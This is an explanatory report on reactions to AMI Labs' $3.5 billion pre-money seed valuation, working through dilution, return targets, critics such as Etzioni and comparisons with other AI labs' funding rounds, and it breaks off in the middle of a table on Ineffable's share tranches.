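# Skeptical and enthusiastic reactions to AMI Labs' $3.5 billion valuation

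## What did AMI Labs raise, and what does the $3.5 billion figure mean?

Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, is an artificial intelligence research company based in Paris. Its best-known founder is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing. He previously spent twelve years at Meta, first as founding director of its AI research laboratory and then as chief AI scientist. On 10 March 2026 AMI, which had about a dozen employees and nothing to sell, announced that it had raised $1.03 billion (about €890 million) from investors, on terms that valued the company at $3.5 billion before their money arrived.

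Some commentators took the price as a sign of an AI bubble. Others welcomed a large investment in an alternative to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some of the press saw the deal as Europe taking on Silicon Valley. These reactions often did not separate whether the price was sensible, whether LeCun's science is right and whether the deal was good for Europe, even though a person can think the science is sound and the price absurd. All of the reactions start from the same few facts about the deal, which reporters did not always state in the same way.

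### From Meta to the announcement

LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, according to *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation for* (Smith, 2025). He stayed until the end of the year. Meta was putting more effort into LLMs, which LeCun had long argued would not reach human-level intelligence, and he wanted to continue his own research programme elsewhere.

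A month later, *Meta’s Yann LeCun targets $3.5 billion valuation for new AI startup* (Kachwala, 2025), a Reuters article, cited a Financial Times report that LeCun was in early talks to raise €500 million, then about $586 million, at a valuation of about €3 billion. The company had not officially launched. *Yann LeCun confirms his new ‘world model’ startup, reportedly seeks $5B+ valuation* (Bort, 2025), a TechCrunch article, reported that LeCun confirmed the company's existence on LinkedIn the same day. LeCun would be executive chairman, and the chief executive would be Alexandre LeBrun, the founder of Nabla, a French startup that makes medical transcription software. Nabla agreed to be a partner and use AMI's models as they appeared.

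The round AMI announced in March was 78% larger than its December target. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) names five investors that co-led it: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, the private investment firm of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. The corporate backers include the chipmaker Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota's venture arm and Sea, the Singaporean owner of the shopping site Shopee. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. Company filings show at least 67 investors and a fundraising that closed in two and a half weeks, according to The French Tech Journal's *AMI*. Meta, LeCun's former employer, did not invest, although he told Reuters that he was talking with the company about using AMI's technology in its smart glasses.

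At least three of the five firms leading the round already knew LeCun or LeBrun. Cathay Innovation and HV Capital were investors in Nabla, as was LeCun, and StrictlyVC described LeCun as an adviser to Hiro Capital while the talks were under way. Denis Barrier, Cathay's chief executive, said of the first discussion about AMI that "it wasn't a pitch", in a statement that accompanied Cathay Innovation's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026). Such ties are ordinary in venture capital, but they matter a little to anyone who treats the price as an outsider's judgment.

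News reports also differed on how old the company was. Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) described AMI as "not yet three months old". The New York Times article that DT Next ran in India as *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn* gave its age as one month. The Next Web's *Yann LeCun just raised $1bn to prove the AI industry has got* (2026) placed the announcement four months after the founding. The company's early history explains most of the difference. According to a timeline in The French Tech Journal, the founders incorporated the company in Paris in December 2025 as PengyouCo, with €10,000 of share capital, and renamed it AMI in January 2026. LeCun joined as executive chairman in February, according to the same timeline. Four months is roughly the time since LeCun announced his exit from Meta, and one month probably counts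 from his formal arrival. Bloomberg's figure is preferable because it fits the date of incorporation.

### What the $3.5 billion measures

The deal was a seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. The next round, called a Series A, usually follows once the company has made progress with the seed money. Seed rounds are normally small, but LeCun called this one "probably the largest for a European company" (Tech.eu, *Yann LeCun’s Paris-based AI world model startup raises more than $1BN*). The round also made AMI a unicorn, a private company valued at $1 billion or more.

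Nobody paid $3.5 billion for AMI. Investors in a private company agree a price for each new share, and the valuation is that price multiplied by the number of shares. The answer depends on which shares one counts. Pre-money valuation counts only those that existed before the round, so it is the value that founders and investors agree the company has without the new cash. Post-money valuation adds the new shares, and therefore the new cash:

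post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

$3.5 billion + $1.03 billion = $4.53 billion

The new investors' stake is their money divided by the post-money figure. Here that is 1.03 ÷ 4.53, or about 22.7%.

The French Tech Journal's timeline lists 1,000,000 AMI shares in December 2025. If that number was unchanged in March, the $3.5 billion pre-money valuation priced each share at $3,500, and $1.03 billion bought about 294,000 new ones. The total rose to roughly 1,294,000, of which the new investors held 22.7%. Someone who had owned 10% of AMI now owned about 7.7%, a reduction called dilution. Voting power does not necessarily fall by the same proportion, because one class of AMI's shares has ten times the voting rights of the others, and the filings show the founders keeping firm control of the company.

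The $3.5 billion valuation was pre-money, or, as Bloomberg put it, "not including dollars raised". The press release on Cathay's site uses the term "pre-money", as does that day's Reuters report, *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion for alternative AI* (Paul and Rooprai, 2026). Gide, a law firm that advised several of the investors, also describes the valuation as pre-money. AMI's own launch note doesn't give a valuation.

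Other outlets did not clearly distinguish the pre-money and post-money figures. The New York Times wrote that the round "values the company at $3.5 billion", and SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) describes AMI as "now valued" at that sum. Tech.eu gave a "$3.5bn valuation" without specifying which kind. Oreskovic (2026), in the Fortune newsletter *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on*, wrote "now valued at $3.5 billion pre-money", but the company's value after the investment is the post-money figure, about $4.53 billion.

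A critic who quotes $3.5 billion as AMI's value after the round understates the price they are criticising, because that figure is the pre-money valuation. If it were post-money, the company without its new cash would have been worth $2.47 billion, and the investors would have received 29.4% of the company for the same money. They paid about 42% more per share than that. The pre-money figure is still more useful for judging what the investors thought they were buying, since it leaves out the billion dollars of new cash and covers only the founders, their research programme and about a dozen employees.

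### Did the price rise between December and March?

The reported valuation was about €3 billion in December, and the pre-money valuation was about €3 billion in March. It is unclear whether the valuation changed, because the reports do not specify whether the December figure was pre-money or post-money. Kachwala wrote of a value "ahead of its official launch" and Smith of a value before launch, but neither phrase shows whether the figure included the new money. Bort's article has €3 billion in the text and "$5B+" in the headline. The headline figure is too high under any reading of the reported terms, since even €3 billion pre-money plus €500 million is only about $4.1 billion.

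| | Pre-money | New money | Post-money | New investors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December target, if €3 billion was pre-money | €3.0 billion | €0.5 billion | €3.5 billion | 14.3% |
| December target, if €3 billion was post-money | €2.5 billion | €0.5 billion | €3.0 billion | 16.7% |
| March round | €3.0 billion | €0.89 billion | €3.89 billion | 22.9% |

(The last stake differs slightly from the 22.7% above because the euro amounts are rounder.)

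On the first reading, AMI's pre-money valuation stayed the same while the round grew. The Next Web reported that demand went well beyond the original target and that, by LeCun's account, AMI could choose among investors. AMI could have used that demand to raise its price, but on this reading it sold more shares at the old price, so its existing owners gave up nearly 23% of the company instead of the planned 14% or so. On the second reading, the pre-money valuation rose by a fifth in under three months, from €2.5 billion to €3 billion.

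The first reading seems more likely because the same round number appears in March, labeled as pre-money, but this is an inference. If it is right, the rush of investors is evidence that many were willing to invest at a €3 billion valuation, but not of how much higher they would have gone. It would also mean that the valuation dates from talks held before AMI officially launched.

### What the money is for

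A world model is an AI system that predicts how the state of the world changes, including in response to actions, so that it can plan. For example, a system controlling a robot arm that has to put a cup on a shelf uses camera images to estimate where the cup, the shelf and the arm are. It then predicts the results of several possible movements and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. After the arm moves, the system looks again and repeats the process. AMI's press release similarly describes its aim as systems that predict "how actions lead to consequences" and plan sequences of actions under real-world constraints. The training material is mainly visual, according to *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup with Singapore as a key*, an article from Singapore's Economic Development Board.

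LeCun proposed his design for such a system, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), in 2022. An LLM trains mainly by predicting the next piece of text. It assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. In a JEPA, a network called an encoder turns what the system has observed, *x*, into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. An encoder does the same for the missing or future part, *y*. A predictor then estimates the second embedding from the first, taking account of an action, *a*, where there is one. Training reduces the distance between predictor(encoder(*x*), *a*) and encoder(*y*), so the system never has to reproduce *y* itself. LLMs form internal summaries too, but their training measures the error on the text. In a video of a tree-lined road, a JEPA can track the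 cars and leave out the unpredictable motion of each leaf. The training method has to prevent the encoder from giving every scene the same embedding, which would make prediction perfect but useless.

LeCun's objection applies to many video generators as well as chatbots. He told Reuters that predicting the next word or pixel would not by itself produce broadly capable agents. The term "world model" describes what a system does, and JEPA is one design for such a system. Google DeepMind and AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, are also developing world models, so world models could succeed without AMI succeeding.

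AMI was not close to having a product in March 2026. LeBrun warned that it would not have a product in three months or revenue in six. The Next Web reported the same point from LeCun and added that the company had no near-term prospect of either. LeCun said that the first year would go to research and development, with "between 20 and 30" new hires very soon, according to the AFP report that ran as eNCA's *French AI startup AMI announces $1bn raised in funding*. AFP reported that talks with corporate partners could come within six to twelve months, while The Next Web, citing AFP, gave one to two years. AMI's intended first customers are manufacturers, carmakers, aerospace companies and drug makers, which run complicated physical operations. Household robots would come later.

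Within three to five years, LeCun's larger goal is to have "fairly universal intelligent systems" that can be used for almost any task that calls for an intelligent machine, including driving and robotics. With no income or further fundraising, the $1.03 billion would let AMI spend an average of about $340 million a year over three years, or a little over $200 million a year over five.

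## Why did critics think the price was too high?

Objections to the price began while AMI was still negotiating it. On 19 December 2025 Smith wrote in Fortune that the "spectacular valuation for a pre-revenue startup" had added to fears of an AI investment bubble, but did not name anyone who had these fears about AMI in particular. (A pre-revenue startup does not yet earn money from customers.) Industry leaders had already warned that excitement about AI might be growing faster than the businesses themselves. Smith thought AMI's fundraising could test whether even the most respected researchers could raise money at such valuations without commercial results.

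Most of the later criticism was just as general. Few critics criticized AMI's price specifically, and some of the best-known objections were first made about other labs.

### A complaint about a whole class of companies

In October 2025 the journalist Derek Thompson listed Thinking Machines, the startup of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, among the signs of a bubble. It had raised $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation with no product, and had refused to tell investors what it was trying to build. One investor described a meeting with Murati as "the most absurd pitch meeting". AMI had no product either, but LeCun had published his design in 2022, so investors could read about what they were paying to test.

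In *The AI boom is driving valuations sky-high almost overnight* (Garfinkle, 2025), Tom Biegala, founding partner of the venture firm Bison Ventures, said investors were paying high prices for the "option value" of a lab becoming the next OpenAI or Anthropic, meaning a claim on a large gain that may never come. He expected that many labs would not grow into their valuations and that some investors would lose money. Garfinkle reports that investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $183 billion by the end of November. An investor who thinks a new lab has even a small chance of following that path can justify a high price for it.

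Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree Capital, warned of a bubble in internet shares shortly before it burst in 2000. In his memo *Is It a Bubble?*, Marks (2025) considered whether AI was in a bubble too. According to The Irish Times' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025), the memo's causes for concern include startups with "no clear product" raising billion-dollar seed rounds. That describes AMI's round almost exactly, but the newspaper published its summary five days before the first reports of AMI's talks. The newspaper also called the memo more cautious than Marks's earlier warnings.

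When AMI announced its round on 10 March 2026, some outlets prominently noted that it had no product or revenue. Capacity's *AI godfather, Yann LeCun who thinks LLMs are a dead-end* (2026) described "a company with no product, no revenue and no near-term prospect of either". VKTR used nearly the same words that day and added that AMI admitted as much. Yet neither outlet concluded that investors had overpaid. Capacity took the round as a sign of their conviction, and VKTR as a vote of confidence. Without revenue, nobody can check AMI's valuation against its sales or profits, as is commonly done, so it is hard either to justify the price or to prove it wrong.

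Some criticism of AMI was not about the price. Improve the News' *Yann LeCun's AI Startup Raises $1B Seed Round With $3.5B Valuation* (2026), a digest of competing views, includes the criticisms that LLM developers are already solving the problems LeCun points to and that he presents earlier researchers' ideas as his own.

LeCun himself agreed that the round was "very large" in *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, Knees and Holtermann's (2026) interview with him for the German business newspaper Handelsblatt. He said that the people involved had started calling it a "coconut" round instead of a seed round. A billion dollars is a lot for a startup to raise at any valuation, but whether investors paid too much depends on how much of the company they bought.

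### Etzioni's "virgin unicorns"

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, made the fullest argument against such prices in May 2026. His GeekWire essay "The Virgin Unicorns" covers twelve AI labs that investors value at more than $1 billion each, although he says none has a commercial product. Together they had raised about $30 billion at a combined valuation of about $127 billion, more than Ford and General Motors are worth. AMI has the lowest valuation of the twelve, at less than 3% of the total. Project Prometheus, co-founded by Jeff Bezos, and Safe Superintelligence together make up 55%.

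Etzioni's table lists AMI at its pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. At least one other entry seems to be post-money. The table lists Thinking Machines at $12 billion, which is the $10 billion Thompson reported plus $2 billion of new money. Using AMI's post-money valuation of $4.53 billion would move it from twelfth place to ninth but raise the total by less than 1%, so the inconsistency makes little difference to Etzioni's argument.

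Etzioni sees four patterns in this group of labs. The first is that investors are "pricing CVs, not products". About four-fifths of the founders have doctorates, and nearly every lab has founders from DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley or Stanford. AMI's founders came mainly from Meta's research laboratory, but LeCun's reputation makes the company a clear case of what he calls the pedigree premium.

However, investors behaved this way long before the current boom. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. Asked what had mattered most in their successful investments, 56% named the team and 9% the technology. Among early-stage investors, the figures were 64% and 6%. The survey records investors' beliefs, which may be wrong, and believing in good teams helps an investor choose a company but not decide what to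 pay for it. Still, paying for people before there is a product is normal at this stage, although the amount is unusual in AMI's case.

Etzioni's second pattern is that Nvidia has invested in nine of the twelve labs, including AMI. Nvidia sells the chips that AI labs use, and Etzioni argues that its investments also bring it commitments to buy computing power and early knowledge of promising work. If he is right, Nvidia can afford to pay more for a share than an investor who gets only the share, so its participation is weaker evidence of a fair price than an ordinary fund's. Nvidia did not lead AMI's round, though.

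The third pattern is the number of investors. Each round brought in ten to twenty of them, including banks, large companies and state investment funds, because the sums were too large for venture firms alone. AMI had far more, at least 67, so the average contribution was at most about $15 million, which would be a small loss for Samsung or Nvidia. Investors with so little at stake may not have bargained hard over the price.

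Finally, every lab in the group argues that AI needs more than larger LLMs, such as world models, new chips or a different way of training. Etzioni complains that investors have so far bought only this argument. AMI fits the description well, since its whole purpose is to test LeCun's alternative.

These patterns explain how a price could rise without any customers to support it. To argue that the prices will end badly, Etzioni turns to history. He rejects the usual comparison with the dot-com companies of the late 1990s, such as Webvan and Pets.com, because they had products and failed on their business models. He prefers three more recent companies that raised large sums on their founders' reputations:

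- Magic Leap, which made augmented-reality headsets, raised $3.5 billion over nine years and released a product that flopped.
- Quibi, a streaming service for short videos, raised $1.75 billion and lasted six months.
- Inflection AI raised $1.5 billion. In 2024 Microsoft hired its team and licensed its technology, which left little of the company behind.

Etzioni chose these examples because they failed, so they show that famous founders can lose a great deal of other people's money, but not how often this happens. Quibi is also a poor match for AMI because it was a media business with no scientific question to answer, and it failed once customers could try it. Inflection is closer, since it was an AI lab whose main asset was its researchers. Its fate suggests a lab can fail as an independent company while its team and technology remain valuable to somebody else.

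### The comparison with biotech

Etzioni thinks biotechnology is the closest parallel. A company developing a new drug may spend a decade and $1 billion before it can sell anything, and a drug that has not yet reached human trials has less than a 10% chance of reaching the market. About 80% of the biotech companies that first sold shares to the public in 2021 had no revenue. Investors accept this because a few successes can pay for many failures.

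As evidence, Etzioni cites a Bentley University study of 319 biotech companies, *Comparing long-term value creation after biotech and non-biotech IPOs, 1997–2016*. He writes that the group produced over $100 billion in net shareholder value, although more than half of the companies failed. The study's abstract reports growth in shareholder value of more than $100 billion but net value creation of $93 billion, against $411 billion for a matched group of companies from other industries. It also reports only that most of the biotech companies lost value, not that they failed, and the same was true of the matched group. All of these companies had already gone public. A seed-stage company has many more chances to fail before that point, so the study probably makes AMI's odds look better than they are.

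The more important part of the comparison is when investors pay. Biotech investors often promise a sum and pay it in stages, each dependent on a scientific result, so they can keep the rest if an early experiment fails. Etzioni says investors in the twelve labs instead hand over the money in one large round "on the strength of a CV", and that this mismatch will lead to disappointment.

A made-up example shows why staging matters to the price. Suppose AMI's investors had divided their $1.03 billion into four equal payments of $257.5 million, with a scientific test before each payment after the first, and that AMI had an even chance of passing each test. They would always make the first payment, but would make the second only half the time, the third a quarter of the time and the fourth an eighth of the time. On average they would pay

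$257.5 million × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = about $483 million

which is less than half of the full amount. The right to stop paying is worth something. Investors who give it up without getting a lower valuation in return are in effect paying more for their shares.

The venture survey offers some support for the contrast. In it, 31% of healthcare investors named technology as the most important factor in their successes, compared with 7% of information technology investors. Drug investors seem to pay more attention to the science, and so have more reason to make their funding depend on it.

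But biotech investors have an advantage that AMI's investors lack. Drug development has recognised steps, from laboratory work to successive human trials, and each gives a fairly clear result. World models have no agreed equivalent. If AMI's researchers improved a robot's ability to plan but did not solve the general problem, AMI and its investors could easily disagree about whether it had earned its next payment. AMI also has to persuade researchers to leave secure jobs at larger companies, which is harder if its funding could stop after one bad experiment. The seed round is also a stage of sorts, because unless AMI finds revenue first, it will have to go back to investors when the money runs out, and they can refuse. Etzioni's criticism is best understood as a complaint that this first stage is much too large.

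### Does the winner have to be worth $1.3 trillion?

Etzioni also gives the investors' reply that OpenAI once looked just like these companies. It began in 2015 and raised billions of dollars during seven years without a consumer product. By Etzioni's figures, its revenue rose from nothing to more than $10 billion in the three years after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. No biotech company has ever grown so fast. Anthropic also had no product in 2022. On this view, investors such as the venture firm Sequoia accept the likely failures because they hope to own part of the next OpenAI.

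The comparison with OpenAI is a good answer to anyone who thinks a lab without a product can't be worth billions, but it does less to justify any particular price. OpenAI was chosen as an example because it succeeded, and Magic Leap because it failed, so neither shows how likely a new lab is to succeed. The comparison is also imperfect because OpenAI had sold developers access to its GPT-3 model since 2020, which gave it some evidence of demand before ChatGPT.

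Etzioni tries to measure how much success the investors need. Early-stage investors aim for ten times their money, he writes, and most of the twelve labs will return nothing. One winner would then have to produce ten times the value of the whole group:

$127 billion × 10 = $1.27 trillion

He rounds this to $1.3 trillion. The calculation multiplies the value of the companies, rather than the $30 billion invested, because that money bought a stake of only roughly 23%. A tenfold return would be $300 billion, and if the investors own 23% of the winner, it must be worth about $1.3 trillion.

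The calculation is correct if investors need a tenfold return on the group, but that is a very demanding target. Venture investors look for companies that could return ten times their money because they expect many of their other investments to fail. If a fund makes ten equal investments, and three return ten times the money while seven return nothing, the fund triples its money. Actual results are more varied. Investors surveyed by Gompers and colleagues said that, on average, 9% of their past investments had returned more than ten times the money, while 24% had lost money.

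A threefold return is a better measure of what funds hope for overall. Carta's *Q3 2025 VC Fund Performance* says that investors often treat it as the threshold for exemplary performance. Carta, whose software helps startups and funds keep track of who owns what, measures a fund by adding the money it has paid out to the current value of its holdings, then dividing by what its own investors put in. Walker (2025), in *What Percent of VC Funds Hit the 3x Net Target*, examined nearly 2,000 American funds and found that only a minority from any starting year had reached the threshold or were on track for it. Those funds manage $100 million or less, so they are much smaller than many of the investors in the twelve labs, but it is hard to see why larger investors would expect to do three times better. With a threefold target, the winner would need to be worth

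$127 billion × 3 = $381 billion

or less than a third of Etzioni's figure.

That number is somewhat too low for a venture fund, because the threefold target is measured after the fund's charges. A $100 million fund might spend $20 million on management fees and keep 20% of its profits, which are common terms. To give its investors $300 million, it would have to turn the remaining $80 million into $350 million, nearly 4.4 times as much. At that multiple, the winner among the twelve labs would have to be worth about $560 billion. Companies and state funds that invest their own money directly do not pay those charges.

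None of these figures allows for dilution. If the winner sold a 20% stake in each of two later rounds, the $381 billion would become about $595 billion, and Etzioni's $1.3 trillion would become almost $2 trillion. His target is too high, but accounting for the dilution he leaves out raises the answer again. A reasonable range for the group is perhaps $400 billion to $900 billion, which is still an enormous amount to expect from one of twelve companies, most of which have nothing to sell.

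However, the result is only weak evidence about AMI's own price. No investor has to buy all twelve labs in proportion to their size, and AMI's backers do not need AMI to make up for losses at Safe Superintelligence. The sum is a test of whether the prices make sense together, and someone who thinks they do not could still consider AMI one of the better purchases.

### What would AMI have to be worth?

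The entrepreneur Austen Allred raised an objection about AMI's next round. AMI will probably need more money before it makes a profit, and selling new shares will mean more dilution. If its Series A sells 20%, existing owners keep 80% of their previous stakes:

| | After the seed round | After a Series A that sells 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Seed investors | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Everyone else who owned shares | 77.3% | 61.8% |
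| Series A investors | – | 20.0% |

The assumption of 20% is reasonable. *Founders Sell 20 Percent at Seed and 20 Percent at Series A* (Walker, 2024) found that software startups typically sell about that much in each round.

But dilution does not by itself cost anyone money. Suppose AMI sells the new shares at the seed price. The company is worth $4.53 billion before the Series A and $5.66 billion after it, because it has received $1.13 billion in cash. The seed investors' share falls to 18.2%, but that share of $5.66 billion is worth $1.03 billion, which is what they paid.

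A fall in the price can hurt the seed investors. If new investors valued AMI at $2.5 billion before putting in $1 billion, the seed investors' shares would be worth about $570 million, a loss of 45%. A high seed valuation can also be a problem for the company. To avoid selling shares for less than it did in March 2026, AMI has to convince new investors that it is worth at least $4.53 billion before their money, and it may have to do so with research results and very little revenue. A lower seed valuation would have been easier to beat, although the founders would have had to give up more of the company for the same cash.

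The typical stake of 20% may also explain AMI's valuation. Walker says that this figure stays fairly stable from year to year even as valuations rise and fall, because funds aim to own a certain percentage of each company. The amount a startup wants to raise therefore largely determines its valuation. If investors expect 20% and the company wants $1.03 billion, the post-money valuation is $5.15 billion. AMI's was $4.53 billion, so its investors got slightly more than the usual share. By that convention, the deal wasn't expensive. A critic could correctly answer that the convention doesn't show what a company is worth. But then the strange thing about the round is how much money investors were willing to give such a young company, since the valuation largely follows from that amount.

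Gompers and colleagues' survey also found little sign that venture capitalists value companies from their future cash flows, as business schools teach. They rely more on the multiple of their money that they hope to get back. For AMI, that multiple has to be applied to the post-money valuation, so a tenfold return requires a company worth about $45 billion if AMI never issues another share. If it sells 20% in each of two later rounds, the seed investors keep 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of their original percentage, and the required value rises to about $71 billion ($45.3 billion ÷ 0.64).

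| Return to seed investors | No further share sales | One further sale of 20% | Two further sales of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money back | $4.5 billion | $5.7 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Three times | $13.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $21.2 billion |
| Ten times | $45.3 billion | $56.6 billion | $70.8 billion |

Two later sales of 20% are a reasonable assumption, but others are possible. Walker, in *Seed Round 30 Percent Dilution Is Not Market Standard*, gives medians of 18% for a Series A, 15% for a Series B and 10.5% for a Series C. After those three rounds, AMI would need to be worth about $73 billion for its seed investors to make ten times their money, which is close to the result for two sales of 20%. Walker notes that companies in fields such as hardware and biotech may sell more in each round, and AMI's need for computing power could lead it to do the same.

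To be worth $71 billion at ten times its annual revenue, AMI would need sales of about $7 billion a year. OpenAI passed that level within three years of releasing ChatGPT, so it is possible. But AMI intends to begin with manufacturers, carmakers and drug companies, which are likely to take longer to adopt a new system than people who can open a chatbot in a browser. Investors' annual returns also depend on how long the growth takes. Making ten times their money in ten years is a return of about 26% a year, while making three times their money over the same period is about 12%.

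Etzioni, borrowing a phrase from Marks, calls this kind of investing "lottery-ticket thinking," in which the size of the prize leads people to back companies that will almost certainly fail. Whether that is foolish depends on the chance of winning and the size of the prize. Suppose AMI has a 9% chance of great success and will otherwise be worth nothing. The 9% is the share of ordinary venture investments that returned more than ten times the money, and AMI's real odds could be much better or worse. If AMI later sells new shares twice, each time amounting to 20% of the company, it would have to be worth about $79 billion when it succeeds for the seed investors to break even on average, and about $236 billion for them to triple their money on average. For an investor who puts the chance of success at 30%, $71 billion would be enough to triple the money on average.

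People who disagree about AMI's price mostly disagree about its odds of success, and the critics rarely say what odds they assume. An investor who thinks that world models will run the world's factories and robots, and that AMI is likely to build the best ones, could find $4.53 billion cheap. Someone who gives AMI a 1% chance would find that price absurd unless success would make AMI one of the most valuable companies in the world.

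### LeCun's own warning of a bubble

In June 2026 LeCun also warned of an AI bubble, though he was talking about his competitors. In a CNBC interview quoted by TechSpot, he said that AI services were becoming more expensive and that the cost of running them was falling, but "not nearly fast enough". As a result, he said, the companies were losing money, and their investors were paying for much of what customers used. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to raise prices or cut costs, "or there's going to be a big bubble explosion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called the cost of AI for businesses a "huge issue".

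LeCun stands to gain from this argument because, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, he is also selling the alternative. His warning may still be right, but it gives investors who accept it another reason to fund a company like AMI.

LeCun warns that a lab which charges less than its service costs to run loses more money as people use it more. This does not apply directly to AMI, which has no customers to subsidise and can control its losses by deciding how many researchers to hire and how much computing power to buy. But OpenAI and Anthropic have large revenues and could raise their prices, as LeCun suggests, while AMI depends on investors to pay for everything until it has something to sell.

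A collapse among the LLM companies would probably affect AMI in other ways. If Biegala is right that investors value new labs for their chance of becoming the next OpenAI, a fall in OpenAI's value would make that chance worth less. Investors who had lost money on LLMs might also refuse to fund another AI company that was years from a profit. But the failure of LLM businesses might instead help AMI by persuading people that LeCun had been right and by making researchers and computing power cheaper to hire. Much would depend on timing, since AMI could wait out a short crash with several years of money in the bank, but a crash just before its Series A could force it to sell shares at a much lower price.

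LeCun evidently thinks some young AI companies are worth investing in. In August 2026 he joined 224 Ventures, a fund with more than $100 million for early-stage AI startups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*). The fund plans to invest $1 million to $5 million at a time, so it could back at least 20 companies with $100 million, about a tenth of what AMI raised in its seed round.

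## How did the price compare with those of similar AI labs?

AMI's valuation was slightly low for an AI lab that raised about a billion dollars with little or nothing to sell. Based on the announced figures, its investors also got a larger share of the company for their money than investors in similar labs did. This is evidence against the idea that LeCun's fame won him an unusually high price, but it doesn't rebut Etzioni's view that investors are overpaying for all of these labs.

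### The rounds side by side

The closest comparisons are with Safe Superintelligence, Ineffable Intelligence, Flapping Airplanes, Thinking Machines and World Labs, whose founders were already well known in AI research. Safe Superintelligence is the company of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Ineffable Intelligence is the London lab of David Silver, previously a leading researcher at DeepMind. Flapping Airplanes, in San Francisco, is trying to train AI with much less data and computing power.

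Most of the valuations below come from Etzioni's table in GeekWire, which does not mark them as pre-money or post-money. The figures for Flapping Airplanes come from *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Reuters reported the valuation and staff numbers for Safe Superintelligence's seed round at the time. Where it is unclear whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money, the table below gives a range covering both.

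| Lab and date | Raised | Reported valuation | Pre-money valuation | Share sold | Employees | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion (unclear) | $4–5 billion | 17–20% | 10 | None |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion (unclear) | $30–32 billion | about 6% | – | None |
| Thinking Machines, July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion (post-money) | $10 billion | 17% | – | None at the time |
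| World Labs, February 2026 | $1 billion | about $5 billion (unclear) | $4–5 billion | 17–20% | – | Marble, in limited release |
| AMI, March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion (pre-money) | $3.5 billion | 23% | about 12 | None |
| Ineffable, spring 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion (probably post-money) | $4 billion | 22% | – | None |
| Flapping Airplanes, October 2026 | $1 billion | $6 billion (unclear) | $5–6 billion | 14–17% | – | None |

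AMI has the lowest pre-money valuation in the table, however the unclear figures are read. The headline numbers also put AMI lowest, but they exaggerate the gap. AMI's $3.5 billion is 31% below Ineffable's $5.1 billion, but Ineffable's figure probably includes the new cash, while AMI's does not. Without that cash, Ineffable's valuation is $4 billion, and AMI's is about 12% lower.

Ineffable's $5.1 billion valuation is probably post-money, since subtracting the $1.1 billion it raised leaves exactly $4 billion, a round number of the kind people negotiate. The same subtraction gives $4 billion for two other labs in Etzioni's list, Recursive Superintelligence ($4.65 billion less $650 million) and Humans& ($4.48 billion less $480 million). It gives $4.03 billion for Unconventional AI, which is developing a new kind of chip. World Labs' pre-money valuation would also be about $4 billion if its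 $5 billion figure was post-money.

These companies have different plans, and they raised between $475 million and $1.1 billion each. Investors may have been paying a going rate of roughly $4 billion for a famous team with a new idea, with little adjustment for what the idea was. AMI's price was also a round number, €3 billion, or about $3.5 billion.

The discount made little difference to AMI's existing owners. At a pre-money valuation of $4 billion, they would have sold 20.5% of the company for the same $1.03 billion, instead of 22.7%. The discount may have been because World Labs was older and had a tool that some customers could use, and because Flapping Airplanes raised its money seven months after AMI, when investors may have been willing to pay more. It is hard to find a similar lab that makes AMI look expensive, but given these differences, the table does not show that AMI was a bargain.

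### The price per employee

AMI Labs' $3.5 billion valuation works out to about $290 million for each of its dozen employees. Safe Superintelligence's earlier seed round valued that company at $400 million to $500 million per employee.

The ratio does show that investors were paying for very little that already existed. A company with a dozen people has no sales force, few finished systems and little organisation, so nearly all of its value must come from what the founders do with people they have not hired yet.

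Valuation per employee is a poor measure of whether the price was too high, though, because it changes so easily. LeCun said in March that AMI would soon hire 20 to 30 people. If it hired 25, the same valuation would come to about $95 million per employee, even if the science and its prospects stayed the same. An average is also misleading when investors care mainly about a few of the people. AMI might not have raised the money at all without LeCun, whereas losing one of its newest engineers would hardly have changed its value.

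### How a headline valuation can mislead

A headline valuation applies the latest share price to every share, which works well enough if all the investors in a round paid the same price. Ineffable's investors apparently paid different prices. Company filings reportedly show that Ineffable sold the first tranche, or part of the round, for $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million, and sold the rest about a month later at the much higher price.

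For example, suppose that Ineffable began with 1,000,000 shares, that the $1.1 billion includes both tranches and that $5.1 billion is the post-money valuation. Investors in the first tranche paid $55 a share, so they got 200,000 shares for $11 million. Investors put in the remaining $1.089 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $4.01 billion, or about $3,340 for each of the 1,200,000 existing shares.

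| | Paid | Shares | Final stake | Value at the headline price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
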